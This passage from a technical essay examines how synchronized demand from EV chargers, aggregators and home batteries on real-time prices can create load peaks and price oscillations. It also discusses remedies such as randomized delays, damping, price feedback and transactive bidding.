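where N is the number of chargers and p is the power of each. As with staggered tariff groups, spreading the starts lowers the peak only when D is longer than S. For three-hour sessions, a delay of ten minutes or even thirty does nothing to the peak.

| Arrangement for a million cars | Rate of increase | Highest load | Last car finishes after |
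|---|---|---|---|
| All start together | 7 GW at once | 7 GW | 3 h |
| Random delay up to 10 minutes | 12 MW a second | 7 GW | 3 h 10 min |
| Random delay up to 30 minutes | 4 MW a second | 7 GW | 3 h 30 min |
| Random start in the first 3 hours | 0.65 MW a second | 7 GW | 6 h |
| Sessions spread evenly over 6 hours | Depends on the schedule | 3.5 GW | 6 h |

In the fourth arrangement, demand climbs slowly to 7 GW and then falls slowly. Every car has to finish within six hours, so none can start more than three hours in. At that point the last cars are starting just as the first are about to stop, so all of them are charging at once. Halving the peak requires a different pattern, such as charging half the cars in the first three hours and the other half in the last three.

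In principle, chargers could spread their demand evenly across the cheap period without any coordination. If each one chose half of the period at random, the total in each half would stay within a few megawatts of 3.5 GW, because a million independent choices average out. The split would be less reliable on a street with ten cars, where eight or more would choose the same half about one night in nine. Cars also arrive late, leave early and need different amounts of charge, which makes an exact division into two halves impossible.

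A million cars would not normally draw 7 GW, since most owners do not charge every night. At Rowland's rate of two or three times a week, it would take roughly 2.3 to 3.5 million cars. At any scale, the delay removes the sudden jump, which matters to the national grid, but it hardly helps a local transformer. Transformers can carry up to twice their rated load for a short time, according to a US laboratory report that Bailey and colleagues cite, while long and repeated overloads wear them out. Starting a three-hour overload ten minutes later makes little difference to that wear.

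Rowland's data fit this reasoning. By November 2024 the rule covered newly sold chargers, and the night peak was still twice the evening peak. The meters recorded demand every half-hour, so a ten-minute delay would barely show in the data.

### Scheduling by an aggregator

An aggregator is a company that controls many customers' devices as a group. The aggregator in the Alberta experiment was Optiwatt, which makes a charging app. Drivers in the managed group told the app when they needed to leave, and Optiwatt charged the ten cars on each virtual transformer in sequence so that their combined load stayed within its available capacity. Optiwatt exceeded that limit only when cars would otherwise not have been ready in time. Drivers earned 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour charged at home, but lost that day's reward if they pressed a button to charge immediately.

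Violations fell by 49 per cent in the expensive hours and by 46 per cent in the cheap ones. Peak demand on an average transformer was 17 per cent lower than in the flat-price group and 33 per cent lower than in the group with cheap hours. Random delay could not have achieved this, because it does not account for the transformer's limit or how long each car can wait.

Dallinger and Wietschel had preferred prices partly because they expected drivers to resist outside control, but the drivers in Alberta overrode the company on only 44 of 5,743 charging days, less than 1 per cent. When the researchers offered managed charging to the flat-price group at the end, 34 of the 35 who answered accepted, and 28 of them were still taking part six months later. All of these people had volunteered for a charging trial, so owners in general might be less willing.

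The managed group moved little of its charging out of the evening, because Optiwatt's software accounted only for the transformers. If the main problem is having too few power stations to meet demand at six o'clock, cheap night hours may help more than managed charging. Bailey and colleagues suggest that software could account for both transformers and power stations, but they did not test this.

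An aggregator might prevent a peak, but it can also cause one. In the trial by Samende and colleagues, an aggregator called ev.energy was already scheduling each car, but only to suit its owner's tariff. It had no information about the load on the local network, and its schedules produced the peak at one in the morning. By contrast, Brattle's *Demonstrating the Full Value of Managed Electric Vehicle Charging* (2026) describes management that limits the combined load of customers who share local equipment. Using data from 58 cars, the consultancy reports that active management reduces both the jump at the start of cheap hours and the total peak.

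Samende and colleagues propose paying aggregators to spread the load. The local network operator would give each aggregator a capacity limit based on past demand and current conditions. The aggregator would earn a fixed amount for each kilowatt-hour below the limit and a bonus for making its demand more even, and it could lose part of the payment for exceeding the limit. The aim is to keep demand between 40 and 70 per cent of the limit. Samende and colleagues left real-time operation to future work.

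Random delay remains useful under such a scheme because an aggregator with a million cars can start them all with a single faulty command. The British rule covers any change in charging power, so it would usually spread those starts over ten minutes.

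## Home batteries that all read the same hourly price

Under real-time pricing, a household pays a retail price that follows the wholesale price at short intervals, often hourly. Every home battery on such a tariff reads the same price, so the batteries can respond at the same time even though the cheap hours change from day to day and follow no fixed timetable. A home battery is also easier to automate than a car or a heat pump, because nobody needs it to be full by a particular time and delaying its charging doesn't leave a room cold.

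### A simple rule for buying electricity

Han and colleagues modeled the total load of many such households. Each household's consumption varies at random around an average of 0.5 kW. The price follows a separate random process, fitted to German market prices. A controller charges the battery whenever the price is below an acceptable level. When the price is above that level, the household runs on the battery for as long as the charge lasts.

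The acceptable level falls as the battery fills, from 40 for an empty battery to 20 for a full one in the sample settings. At a price of 30, an almost empty battery therefore charges and an almost full one does not. (One sentence of the paper has this relation the wrong way round, but the equation and the sample settings agree with each other.)

A household that follows this rule with a 40 kWh battery can cut its electricity cost by more than a factor of four. If the household uses 0.5 kW, a full battery lasts 80 hours, so it can avoid buying electricity through more than three days of high prices. Few homes now have that much storage. Batteries installed under Australia's rebate programme average about 25 kWh, and German simulations often assume much less. The saving also depends on prices in the cheap hours staying low, however many households buy then.

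### Why the total no longer averages out

Without batteries, the load per household in the model followed a narrow bell curve around 0.5 kW and never exceeded twice the average. With batteries, the distribution had a peak at each end. The lower peak occurred when households ran on their batteries and took little from the grid. When they were all charging, each household drew 2 kW on top of its ordinary 0.5 kW, which put the upper peak at about 2.5 kW per household, five times the average.

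A load of that size is not unusual in this model. Apart from losses, the households still use 0.5 kW on average, so if their load were always either zero or 2.5 kW, it would be 2.5 kW a fifth of the time.

As with any group of correlated devices, adding households does not help beyond a certain point. Let m be the average load per household that a particular price history produces, and let v be the variance of a single household's load around m. If the households differ only by chance once the price history is given, the variance of the load per household is

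Var(m) + E(v)/N

where N is the number of households and E(v) is the average of v over all price histories. Only the second term shrinks as N grows. The first comes from the shared price.

In the simplified case with two levels, m is 2.5 kW for a fifth of the time and zero otherwise. The first term gives a standard deviation of 2.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 1 kW, twice the average load, whether there are a thousand households or a million. If 10,000 households charged the same amount at independent times, the standard deviation would be 0.01 kW. The central limit theorem, which explains why sums of many independent quantities follow a bell curve, still applies to the small differences between homes that have seen the same prices, but not to the total load over a year in which the price keeps changing.

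### Peaks after a long expensive spell

The load does not always peak when the price is lowest. Suppose the price stays at 50 for four days, so that every 40 kWh battery runs empty, and then drops to 30. An empty battery charges at any price below 40, so all of them start at once and the load reaches 2.5 kW per household. As they fill, the highest price at which they will charge falls to 30, and they stop. If the price later slides slowly to 22, the lowest of the week, each small drop causes only a little more charging, so the load at 22 can be well below the load at 30.

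A grid operator who watched only for very low prices would miss this peak. Recent prices matter as much as the current price because they determine how empty the batteries are.

Charging power sets the height of the upper peak, while battery capacity mainly affects how often the load reaches that peak and how long it stays there. In the model, a 4 kWh battery is full after two hours of charging and empty after eight hours of average use. In a four-day expensive spell, its owner still buys most electricity at the ordinary rate, and the load is near 0.5 kW most of the time. A 40 kWh battery covers most of the spell and can then charge for up to 20 hours. Larger batteries therefore make the extremes more frequent, until charging takes up about a fifth of the time. Only a very small battery lowers the peak, because 1 kWh of storage can add no more than 1 kW to the average load over an hour.

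In the model, all the batteries have the same size and settings, no controller forecasts prices, and the price does not react to the load. The model also has no local grid, so it gives the size of the peaks but not the damage they might do. The lack of forecasting matters less than some of the other simplifications, because controllers that knew tomorrow's prices would all wait for the cheapest hour instead of buying at the first acceptable price, and the peak would move to that hour.

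### Larger peaks from rarer purchases

Krause, Börries and Bornholdt found far larger peaks in a simpler model in *Econophysics of adaptive power markets* (2013; published in *Physical Review E* in 2015). Bornholdt told the science news site Phys.org, in *A seemingly obvious way to make the electricity market better may actually make it worse* (2015), that consumers with smart meters might create an artificial market with "bubbles and crashes". The model fixes the whole price series in advance and purchases never change it, so it lacks the feedback between price and demand that his description suggests. The market amplifies fluctuations only in that small price movements cause enormous movements in demand.

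The model has a million consumers who never observe one another, each with a task that can wait, such as laundry. Each consumer has a maximum price they will accept, which starts at a random value between 0 and 1, while the average market price is 1. When the market price is at or below that maximum, the consumer uses one unit of electricity and draws a new, lower maximum at random. In any other step, the consumer has a one in a thousand chance of drawing a higher maximum, because waiting tasks pile up.

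Average demand was 979 units per step, so each consumer bought about once in a thousand steps. Demand sometimes rose to more than a hundred times its average. These peaks are much larger than the factor of five in the battery model because each consumer is active so rarely. If each device in a fleet runs for a share a of the time, the fleet draws 1/a times its average load when all the devices run together. This maximum is 5 for batteries that charge a fifth of the time and about 1,000 for these consumers. When Krause and colleagues made purchases ten times as frequent, the maximum fell to about 100, and the highest peaks almost reached it.

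In a run where prices drifted gradually, as real prices tend to, prices were more than three standard deviations below the average only 0.14 per cent of the time, but 16 per cent of all consumption took place at those prices. Consumers saved money, paying 0.65 per unit on average when the average market price was 1.

Krause and colleagues got very similar peaks when they made the price swings smaller, reducing the standard deviation of the price from 1/6 to 1/20. Waiting consumers gradually raise their acceptable prices until the market price meets them, so the peaks occur at different prices. They also got similar results when they used daily closing values of the Dow Jones share index from 1900 to 2007 as a stand-in for real prices.

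Demand at the same price could also vary by more than a factor of ten. It was low if an even lower price had occurred shortly before, because most of the laundry was already done. Bornholdt compared the high demand after a long wait for a price drop to a crowded bar at happy hour.

Krause and colleagues concluded that a price balancing supply and demand could hardly emerge in such a market. Their steep demand curve makes this plausible, but their model cannot test it because its price is set in advance and it has no supply side. When price and demand affect each other, whether the price settles depends on how strongly both supply and demand respond to it. They call it a toy model, and its peaks are best taken as evidence about the mechanism, not as a forecast for any grid.

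### When charging raises the price

A large fleet of batteries would change the price it responds to. *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) reviews 18 simulations of home batteries and local grids. Almost all of them produced new peaks, and none included the batteries' effect on the wholesale price. Hirth argues that this omission accounts for most of the peaks. If a national fleet charges at three in the morning, electricity at three becomes more expensive, and charging at two or four becomes equally attractive.

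Battery charging can affect hourly prices even though most hourly tariffs publish them the day before. A retailer that expects customers to charge at three buys more electricity for that hour in the day-ahead auction, which raises the price those customers later see. If retailers fail to anticipate the charging, traders can profit by buying in advance the electricity that retailers will need, which also raises the price.

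Hirth simulated 100 German households, half of which had solar panels and an 8 kWh, 4 kW battery, and assumed 190,000 identical local grids across the country. With a fixed price series, the batteries raised the local peak, measured as the average of the highest 1 per cent of hours, by 83 per cent. When the price responded to the batteries, they lowered the peak by 6 per cent, and the hours in which the whole fleet charged or discharged at full power fell from 169 to 7 a year. The simulation gave the batteries every price a month ahead, and they still synchronized under the fixed series, which confirms that forecasting alone does not prevent synchronization.

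In a second paper, *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks* (2026), Hirth derives a formula for each case. With a fixed price, the new peak is

B + Xp

where B is the grid's other load in the cheapest hour, X is the number of batteries and p is the charging power of each. This is the same sum as the 0.5 + 2 kW in the model of Han and colleagues. In the German case it gives 78 + 50 × 4 = 278 kW, compared with an old peak of 169 kW.

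With a responding price, the batteries fill the dip in national demand that remains after subtracting wind and solar power. They fill it until the price is the same throughout the charging period, much as water settles at one level. Suppose demand falls and rises again in a V shape, by r gigawatts per hour on each side. If the batteries fill the V to a depth of D gigawatts, the filled part is a triangle of height D and width 2D/r. Its area, D²/r, must equal the energy E that they store, so D = √(rE). A local grid that owns a share s of the storage then has a new peak of

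B + s√(rE)

where B is now its other load at the bottom of the dip. On the critical December night, r was 3.9 GW per hour and the home batteries stored 76 GWh, so D was about 17 GW. One grid's share of 1/190,000 comes to 91 kW. Adding the 68 kW of other load gives 159 kW, slightly below the old peak, and the full simulation gave 163 kW.

According to the two formulas, the peak depends only on charging power when the price is fixed, but with a responding price it depends only on stored energy unless the fleet is very small. In the simulation, doubling the charging power at the same capacity did not change the winter-night charging peak.

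These formulas match Hirth's own simulations, a weaker test than matching measurements from a real grid. The simulations assume that retailers correctly predict how the batteries will respond and that households then charge exactly as predicted. The second paper discloses that Hirth manages a consultancy for the electricity sector and that no client commissioned the paper.

The effect also depends on batteries being spread evenly across the country. When Hirth concentrated them in half as many grids, the charging peak in each rose by 42 per cent. A single suburb full of batteries cannot move the national price, so the price is effectively fixed for that suburb. Prices under a time-of-use tariff also cannot respond to charging.

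Hirth's review includes a British field experiment on this last case by Lopez Garcia and colleagues (2026). It covered 708 low-income households that received solar panels and batteries, on a tariff that was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. The average household's draw from the grid peaked at 2 a.m., about 40 per cent above the evening peak before installation. There is much less field evidence for batteries on hourly prices. Hirth also lists a study by Dyson (2026) of one day in Queensland when the price spiked in the evening. Households with large batteries that paid the wholesale price exported electricity throughout the spike, while the batteries of the major retailers' customers did not. A shared price can evidently make real batteries respond together, but one day's data cannot show how often this overloads a street's grid.

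### How much variety helps

Real batteries differ in size, settings and software. This variety makes their responses less synchronized, but by less than one might hope, and how much depends on what varies.

Giving each battery a different price limit only weakly protects against synchronized charging. In the study by Krause and colleagues, consumers had different limits and changed them at random, but they still bought together when the price fell below nearly everyone's limit. Hourly pricing makes this worse because the price moves in steps. Suppose a fleet's limits are spread evenly between 20 and 40. If the price falls from 40 to 20 in hourly steps of 5, a quarter of the batteries start each hour. If they fill in two hours, at most half the fleet charges at once, but if they need twenty hours, they all end up charging together. If the price falls from 40 to 20 in a single step, they all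 start at once despite their different limits.

Differences between households matter more when the gains from trading are small. Hirth's simulation used identical batteries in homes whose annual consumption ranged from about 1,400 to 15,300 kWh and whose solar panels faced different ways. When prices did not respond to the batteries, the average correlation between the hourly behaviour of two batteries was 0.88. Price differences between hours were large enough to make almost every battery buy from the grid at night and sell later, whatever its owner's habits. When prices did respond, those differences shrank and the batteries used more of their capacity to store their own solar power, which varied between homes. The average correlation fell to 0.54.

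A correlation of 0.54 is still strong. For 50 batteries whose individual loads vary equally, the combined load fluctuates 94 per cent as much as it would with perfect synchronization when the correlation is 0.88, 74 per cent as much when it is 0.54, and only 14 per cent as much when the batteries are independent. The variety among homes therefore probably explains only part of the improvement in Hirth's results, and the rest comes from the fleet charging at lower power over more hours.

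Variety reduced the peak more in *A Distributed Demand-Side Management Framework for the Smart Grid* (2014), which compared 20 identical simulated houses with 20 whose owners allowed their appliances to run at different times. With the most flexible schedules, the varied houses' peak was 55 per cent of the identical houses' peak. The varied houses differed in when they could use electricity at all, and an appliance could not move to a cheap hour that its owner had ruled out. The price in this model also rose with demand, which would have encouraged both groups to spread out their use. Home batteries have few restrictions on when they can run, so the figure probably doesn't apply to them.

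A little variety among the batteries may also make their response predictable. If all batteries are identical and several hours cost exactly the same, their owners have no reason to prefer one hour to another. As soon as one hour is slightly cheaper, the entire fleet shifts its charging to that hour. Retailers who expect this will push up that hour's price, and the fleet will shift to another. Hirth points out that charging can flip back and forth like this without settling. With varied batteries, or with wear costs that rise as a battery works harder, each set of prices leads to a single response, and retailers can plan for it.

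Controllers can also vary their responses deliberately. *Effects of dynamic-demand-control appliances on the power grid frequency* considers appliances that switch off when the frequency of the grid's alternating current drops below a threshold. If they all use the same threshold, they respond simultaneously and can make the frequency oscillate. The paper cites earlier proposals to randomize each appliance's action. The closest evidence on responses to prices comes from electric cars. Hirth's review describes a simulation by Jones and colleagues (2022) of ten American feeders, the lines that supply a district. When cars started charging as soon as the expensive period ended, the peak on the residential feeder rose by 20 per cent, whereas randomizing the start times lowered it by 5 per cent.

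Choosing a charging hour at random costs an owner money when one hour is clearly the cheapest, but nothing when several hours have the same price. A large fleet tends to create such ties when the price responds to its demand. Controllers could then stop the flipping by choosing at random among the equally priced hours. They would have to choose the hours of lowest national demand more often, since an even split would not level out the dip in demand.

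## Passing the wholesale electricity price straight to consumers

Hirth's calculations for home batteries assume that prices and charging plans are already in balance with each other. In *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011) ask whether a market would ever reach such a balance if it passed the wholesale price straight to consumers and their reaction changed the next price. The journal version, Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2012), has the same title and states some of the conclusions more cautiously. Both versions use mathematics and simulation, without measurements from a real market.

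### How the loop works

In much of the United States, grid operators set a new wholesale price every five minutes. In the model, the operator knows what electricity costs to produce but not how consumers will react to a price. Each period has four steps.

1. The operator predicts that demand will be the same as in the last period.
2. It sets the price at the marginal cost of meeting that demand, which is the cost of producing one more unit.
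3. Consumers see the price and decide how much to use.
4. Their consumption becomes the prediction for the next period.

Let D(λ) be the amount that consumers use at price λ, and S(λ) the amount that producers will supply at that price. Producers supply electricity until one more unit would cost them more than they receive. When the operator sets the price at the marginal cost of the predicted demand, it therefore picks the price at which supply equals that demand. Since the prediction is simply the last period's consumption,

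S(λₜ₊₁) = D(λₜ)

where t numbers the periods. At the resting price, S and D are equal and nothing changes. If the price starts out too high, consumers use little, the operator takes this low demand as its forecast, and the next price is too low. Consumers then use too much, and the price after that is too high again.

Economists call this pattern a cobweb. They usually use the term for markets such as farming, where producers choose a quantity before they know the price. Here the operator sets the price before it knows how much electricity consumers will use.

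The problem remains if the price is announced after people have used the electricity. Consumers then have to guess the price, and if they all guess that it will equal the last one, the 2011 manuscript by Roozbehani and colleagues derives the same equation. The only difference is that consumers, rather than the operator, pay for a wrong guess.

### The response ratio θ

Suppose that near the resting price, a rise of 1 euro increases supply by s megawatts and reduces demand by d megawatts. If the price is e euros too high, demand is d × e megawatts below its resting level. The operator then lowers the price until supply has fallen by the same amount, which puts the price d × e/s euros below the resting price. The error in the next period is therefore

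eₜ₊₁ = −θ × eₜ, where θ = d/s.

This θ is the response ratio. θ also equals the price elasticity of demand divided by the price elasticity of supply, ignoring the minus sign, because supply and demand are equal at the resting price. If θ is below one, each error is smaller than the last and the price settles.

Real supply and demand curves bend, so θ varies with price. Roozbehani and colleagues prove that the market settles from any starting price if the largest value of θ over all prices is below one.

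Even a stable market receives constant disturbances, such as a cold evening or a popular football match. Suppose that each period brings a new disturbance of at most κ euros. A disturbance of κ leaves an error of −θκ in the next period, θ²κ in the one after, and so on. At worst these remnants add up to κ(1 + θ + θ² + …) = κ/(1 − θ), and the price can change by at most 2κ/(1 − θ) from one period to the next. Roozbehani and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for curved supply and demand. The average change in supply between periods, in roughly percentage terms, is at most

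C/(1 − θ)

where C depends only on the size of the disturbances. The bound is 2C when θ is 0.5, 10C when it is 0.9 and 100C when it is 0.99.

A market with θ close to 1 can be less volatile than the worst case, which requires disturbances that alternate in direction at exactly the right moments. If the disturbances are independent and random, the standard deviation of the price error in the linear case is 1/√(1 − θ²) times that of the disturbances, or about 2.3 times when θ is 0.9.

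The two versions of the paper differ on what happens when the ratio exceeds one. The manuscript says the market eventually becomes unstable, while the journal version says only that no meaningful upper limit on volatility is available.

### A stable market with a ratio of 2

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as an example in the paper shows. Producing x units costs x², and consumers value x units at √(x − u), where u is a fixed amount that they use at any price. The marginal cost is 2x, so supply at price λ is λ/2. Demand is u + 1/(4λ²). The loop becomes

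λₜ₊₁ = 2u + 1/(2λₜ²).

If u is zero, the conventional ratio of the two elasticities is 2 at every price, and the market never settles. If u is 0.5, the ratio still approaches 2 as the price nears zero, because consumers then use so much extra electricity that the fixed part is a tiny share of the total. The ratio's upper limit is therefore still 2, and the market fails the conventional test. But from a starting price of 1, the price moves to 1.5, 1.22, 1.33, 1.28 and 1.30, and settles at about 1.297, where the ratio is only 0.46. The market also settles from a starting price of 0.1, although the price first jumps to 51.

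Roozbehani and colleagues prove that this market is stable by using a more general version of the ratio:

θ(l) = the largest value of |D′(λ)/S′(λ)| × (S(λ)/D(λ))ˡ

D′ and S′ are the slopes of demand and supply, and l can be any number from zero upwards. Setting l to 1 gives the conventional ratio. At the resting price, S/D is 1, so l only changes how much weight prices further away receive. The market is stable if at least one value of l gives a result below one. For u = 0.5, setting l to 2 gives 0.459, so the market is stable. This stability depends on the fixed demand, and simulations with u below 0.25 did not settle.

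### The same responders in larger numbers

A simpler market with straight supply and demand lines shows how the number of responders affects stability. Suppose supply rises by 100 MW for each euro increase in price, and each responder cuts its use by 1 kW per euro. With 50,000 responders, demand falls by 50 MW per euro, so θ is 0.5.

| Responders | θ | Price error in euros, period by period |
|---|---|---|
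| 50,000 | 0.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25, 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 10, −10, 10, −10, 10 |
| 120,000 | 1.2 | 10, −12, 14.4, −17.3, 20.7 |

With 50,000 responders, an error of 10 euros shrinks to 0.6 euros in four periods, or twenty minutes if prices change every five minutes. With 100,000, the error repeats indefinitely. With 120,000, it grows until the devices reach their limits, and the price then alternates between a high and a low level. Each responder behaves the same way in every row, and an engineer who tested one would find nothing wrong with it.

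The response per device depends partly on how alike the devices are. Suppose 50,000 devices each draw 5 kW and switch off at some price threshold. If the thresholds are spread evenly over 10 euros, each extra euro switches off a tenth of the devices, or 25 MW, and θ is 0.25. If the thresholds are spread evenly over only 2 euros, each extra euro switches off 125 MW and θ is 1.25. If all the thresholds are the same, demand falls by 250 MW at a single price, and no finite θ describes the drop. Synchronization therefore makes oscillation more likely, although a market can oscillate even when its devices have different thresholds.

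Automation can also raise θ. If it multiplies each household's response by five, as in the Canadian experiment with automated appliances, 20,000 homes have the same effect as 100,000 without automation.

### When only some consumers take part

A small share of consumers on real-time prices does little harm, because the rest of demand does not respond to price changes. Roozbehani and colleagues conclude in their 2011 manuscript that such a share "will not have a severe destabilizing effect". In the linear market, θ is 0.05 with 5,000 responders, so an error of 10 euros shrinks to 2.5 cents after two periods.

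Simulations in the paper covered one day with a new price every five minutes. In one, 70 per cent of the original fixed demand stayed fixed and responsive demand made up the rest. Volatility was 2.33 times as high as without real-time pricing. In another, only 7.5 per cent stayed fixed, volatility was 51 times as high, and the market was practically unstable. These two simulations also used different cost functions, so the share of responsive demand explains only part of the difference. In a third set of runs, which all used the same cost function, volatility rose step by step as the fixed share of demand fell.

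A successful pilot with 1 per cent of homes is therefore weak evidence for a scheme that includes most of them. The pilot can measure how each home responds, but θ also depends on how many homes take part.

### Moving the price only part of the way

The operator can damp the loop by changing the price gradually. The undamped rule turns an error of e into −θe, a move of (1 + θ)e. If the price moves only a fraction γ of that distance, the new error is

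eₜ₊₁ = [1 − γ(1 + θ)] × eₜ.

Errors shrink if the number in square brackets lies between −1 and 1, so γ must be below 2/(1 + θ). The best value of γ is 1/(1 + θ), which removes the whole error in one step.

With 120,000 responders and γ = 0.5, the multiplier is −0.1, so an error of 10 euros becomes −1 euro and then 0.1. With the same γ and 300,000 responders, θ is 3 and the multiplier is −1, so the error changes sign each period but never shrinks. With 400,000 responders, the size of the error grows by half each period.

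An operator who expects growth could choose a much smaller γ. Setting it to 0.05 keeps the market stable with up to 3.9 million responders, but with 50,000 responders the market takes nine periods, or 45 minutes, to halve an error. In the MIT News article, Roozbehani acknowledges this drawback of shielding consumers from price changes. The grid may not get a strong response when it needs one, such as when the wind drops.

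He mentions two ways to shield consumers. One is to pass on only part of each change, so that a doubling of the wholesale price raises the bill only slightly. If consumers permanently see half of every change, θ is halved, and the market with 120,000 responders has a ratio of 0.6. Unlike with gradual adjustment, the price consumers see never fully reflects the cost of supply.

The other option is to update prices every hour instead of every five minutes. In the linear model this doesn't change θ, so an unstable market remains unstable. But the swings take twelve times as long, which gives power stations more time to follow them. More power stations can also adjust within an hour than within five minutes, so supply may respond more strongly. That would reduce θ unless consumers became more flexible by as much.

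### Delays and forecasts

The oscillation arises because the operator sets each price from old information. If it could see demand react while it was still choosing the price, it would go straight to the resting price. Older information makes damping harder. Suppose that demand figures reach the operator one period later than before. The error then follows

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)eₜ − γθeₜ₋₁

and, for θ above one, γ has to stay below 1/θ instead of 2/(1 + θ). With 300,000 responders the limit falls from 0.5 to 0.33, so a setting of 0.4 that used to calm the market now makes it oscillate more and more. Without damping, the extra delay leaves the limit at θ = 1 but makes each swing last twice as long.

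Delays that differ between responders make the market more stable. If half of them react at once and the other half one period later, each price error is −θ/2 times the sum of the previous two, and the market is stable for any θ below 2. With 120,000 responders, an error of 10 euros is followed by errors of −6, −2.4, 5.0, −1.6 and −2.1 euros, and the errors eventually fade to zero. A random wait of up to ten minutes, like the one in British car chargers, would probably have a similar effect on a five-minute price.

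The operator gets the same result by predicting demand from the average of the last two periods. But Roozbehani and colleagues found that such forecasts have limited value when supply and demand are curved. They simulated forecasts that combine demand from several past periods, each with a fixed weight. When θ was above 1.05, none of these forecasts made the market settle from every starting price. Some worked up to a θ of about 3, but only if the price started close to its resting level. An averaged forecast also lags behind real changes, such as the rise in demand every morning.

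All these forecasts extrapolate past demand and leave out the effect of the price that the operator is about to announce. An operator that learned the demand curve could allow for this effect, but the curve keeps shifting as households postpone more washing and more batteries run down.

Consumers have little reason to stabilize the market themselves. Roozbehani and colleagues point out that someone who can change consumption instantly loses nothing by reacting to every price. Owners of storage benefit from volatile prices because they profit by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. Volatility does harm power stations, because they cannot change their output quickly.

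### When consumers postpone their use

In the original model, demand depends only on the current price. Zhou, Roozbehani and colleagues (2016), in *Stability Analysis of Wholesale Electricity Markets under Dynamic Consumption Models*, let consumers postpone some of their use and catch up later. Supplying x units costs αx², and a backlog of x units causes an inconvenience worth βx². In the simplified rule that they analyse, consumption is

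uₜ = dₜ − (λₜ − λₜ₋₁)/(2β)

where dₜ is what consumers need in that period. They use less when the price has just risen and more when it has just fallen.

In this model, the market is stable only if the response ratio, α/β, is below one half. (The paper's abstract inverts this ratio, but its theorem and simulations agree.) The limit is lower than in the original model because consumers react to the change in price. A swing from 10 euros below the resting price to 10 euros above it is a change of 20 euros, so the reaction is twice as strong. In the linear market with 100 MW per euro of supply, the critical number of responders would fall from 100,000 to 50,000.

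Just below the limit, the benefit of postponing consumption can be modest. When demand had two peaks a day and the ratio was 0.48, it reduced price swings by about 16 per cent. At 0.51 the market was unstable, but adding a small penalty for departing from planned consumption made it stable again, so even a slight reluctance to shift consumption can help.

### Are consumers responsive enough to matter?

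If few consumers react to prices, θ stays small and the danger is theoretical. Air-conditioner use in Sacramento had a price elasticity of only −0.14. *Dynamic Modeling of Price Responsive Demand in Real-time Electricity Market* (2016) notes that in most markets retail prices do not change for months, so wholesale demand is insensitive to price.

But θ also depends on supply, which responds very little to price when almost every power station is already running. On a tight evening, supply in the linear example might rise by only 20 MW per euro. The 50,000 responders would then give a θ of 2.5, up from 0.5 that morning. Even with a demand elasticity of only 0.14, θ would exceed the limit if the elasticity of supply fell below 0.14.

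*Dynamic Modeling of Price Responsive Demand in Real-time Electricity Market* argues that unresponsive demand makes wholesale prices much more volatile, because prices have to move a long way before anything changes. Suppose a 300 MW power station fails in the linear market. Without responders, the price has to rise by 3 euros. With 50,000 responders, the new resting price is only 300/150 = 2 euros higher, although on the way there the price goes to 3, 1.5, 2.25 and 1.9 euros above its old level. In general, responders reduce the change in the resting price by a factor of 1 + θ, but they also make the price swing around the new resting price.

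Low consumer responsiveness is a weak defence of real-time pricing. The MIT researchers argue that smart meters are pointless unless consumers respond enough to change the pattern of demand. The more real-time pricing changes that pattern, the closer the market comes to the conditions in their model.

### Day-ahead prices

Most households on hourly tariffs see prices fixed the day before, so the feedback between prices and demand occurs once a day instead of every five minutes, leaving far more time to correct a mistake. The model more closely fits batteries that respond to balancing prices within minutes, which researchers have simulated for Belgium.

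A slower feedback loop can still cause problems. In the simulation by Kühnlenz and colleagues, electricity retailers forecast tomorrow's demand from recent days and buy it in a day-ahead auction. Flexible customers then see the prices and move their consumption to the cheap hours. If retailers expect a peak at six in the evening, their bids raise the price at six, and customers shift the peak to cheaper hours. The retailers have then bought too much electricity for six o'clock and too little for the cheap hours, and they must correct the difference in the more expensive balancing market.

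In the simulation, a few flexible customers reduced total costs, but when their share rose above a certain level, balancing costs grew so quickly that total costs rose. Flexible customers still paid less than everyone else, because all of a retailer's customers shared the balancing costs equally. Each household would therefore gain by becoming flexible even when this made electricity more expensive overall.

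These results depend on retailers failing to anticipate how their customers will respond, whereas Hirth assumes that retailers or traders do. A retailer can submit a bid that buys more electricity at three in the morning if the price is low. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* describes such price-sensitive bids for electric cars and reviews a German study by Flath and Gottwalt of 900 households. In that study, charging created a new peak when the price was fixed in advance, but not when it was updated to reflect the charging.

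Kühnlenz and colleagues doubt that separate bids for each hour are enough. A dishwasher runs once, in whichever hour is cheapest. If a retailer bids separately for three o'clock and four o'clock, offering to buy in each hour if the price is low, it may end up buying electricity for both hours or for neither. This objection is convincing for a single appliance. Hourly bids might be a good approximation for a large and varied fleet, but Hirth's model doesn't show how retailers would learn to predict demand correctly.

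### Bidding before anyone acts

Consumers can also tell the market in advance how they will respond to prices, which engineers call transactive control. Each device, or a company acting for many, submits a bid stating how much electricity it would use at each price. The market operator adds up the bids and finds the price at which total demand equals supply. The devices switch on only after this price is set.

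In the linear market with 120,000 responders, the operator can see from the bids that demand will fall by 120 MW for each euro the price rises. If a 300 MW power station fails, the operator can immediately calculate that the price must rise by 300/(100 + 120) = 1.36 euros. Under the original loop, the price would go to 3 euros above its old level, then 0.6 below it, then 3.7 above it, in ever larger swings. With bids, θ no longer has to be below one for the price to settle, because nobody consumes at a wrong price. A computer program does the job of the auctioneer, whom Fisher called a fiction.

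A bid also commits the bidder to a quantity. Kühnlenz and colleagues point out that a published price appears to offer each customer unlimited electricity, although only a limited amount is available at that price. An accepted bid reserves part of that amount.

The drawback is that somebody has to collect all this information. MIT News reports Roozbehani's hunch that the benefits would outweigh the difficulty, but the 2012 paper by Roozbehani and colleagues leaves the value of the information an open question. Bidding also cannot make power stations change their output faster. The paper cites a model by Cho and Meyn in which the operator knows every cost and preference, yet prices are volatile because supply can only change gradually.

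### Field trials of bidding

Household devices have bid in real auctions. Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues (2007) describe a trial on the Olympic Peninsula, west of Seattle, in *Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects*. The trial coordinated home thermostats and water heaters, heating and cooling in commercial buildings, municipal water pumps and several small generators to keep demand within the limits of a local power line. They conclude that a price is an effective signal for managing congestion and that signals every five minutes shifted the controlled demand.

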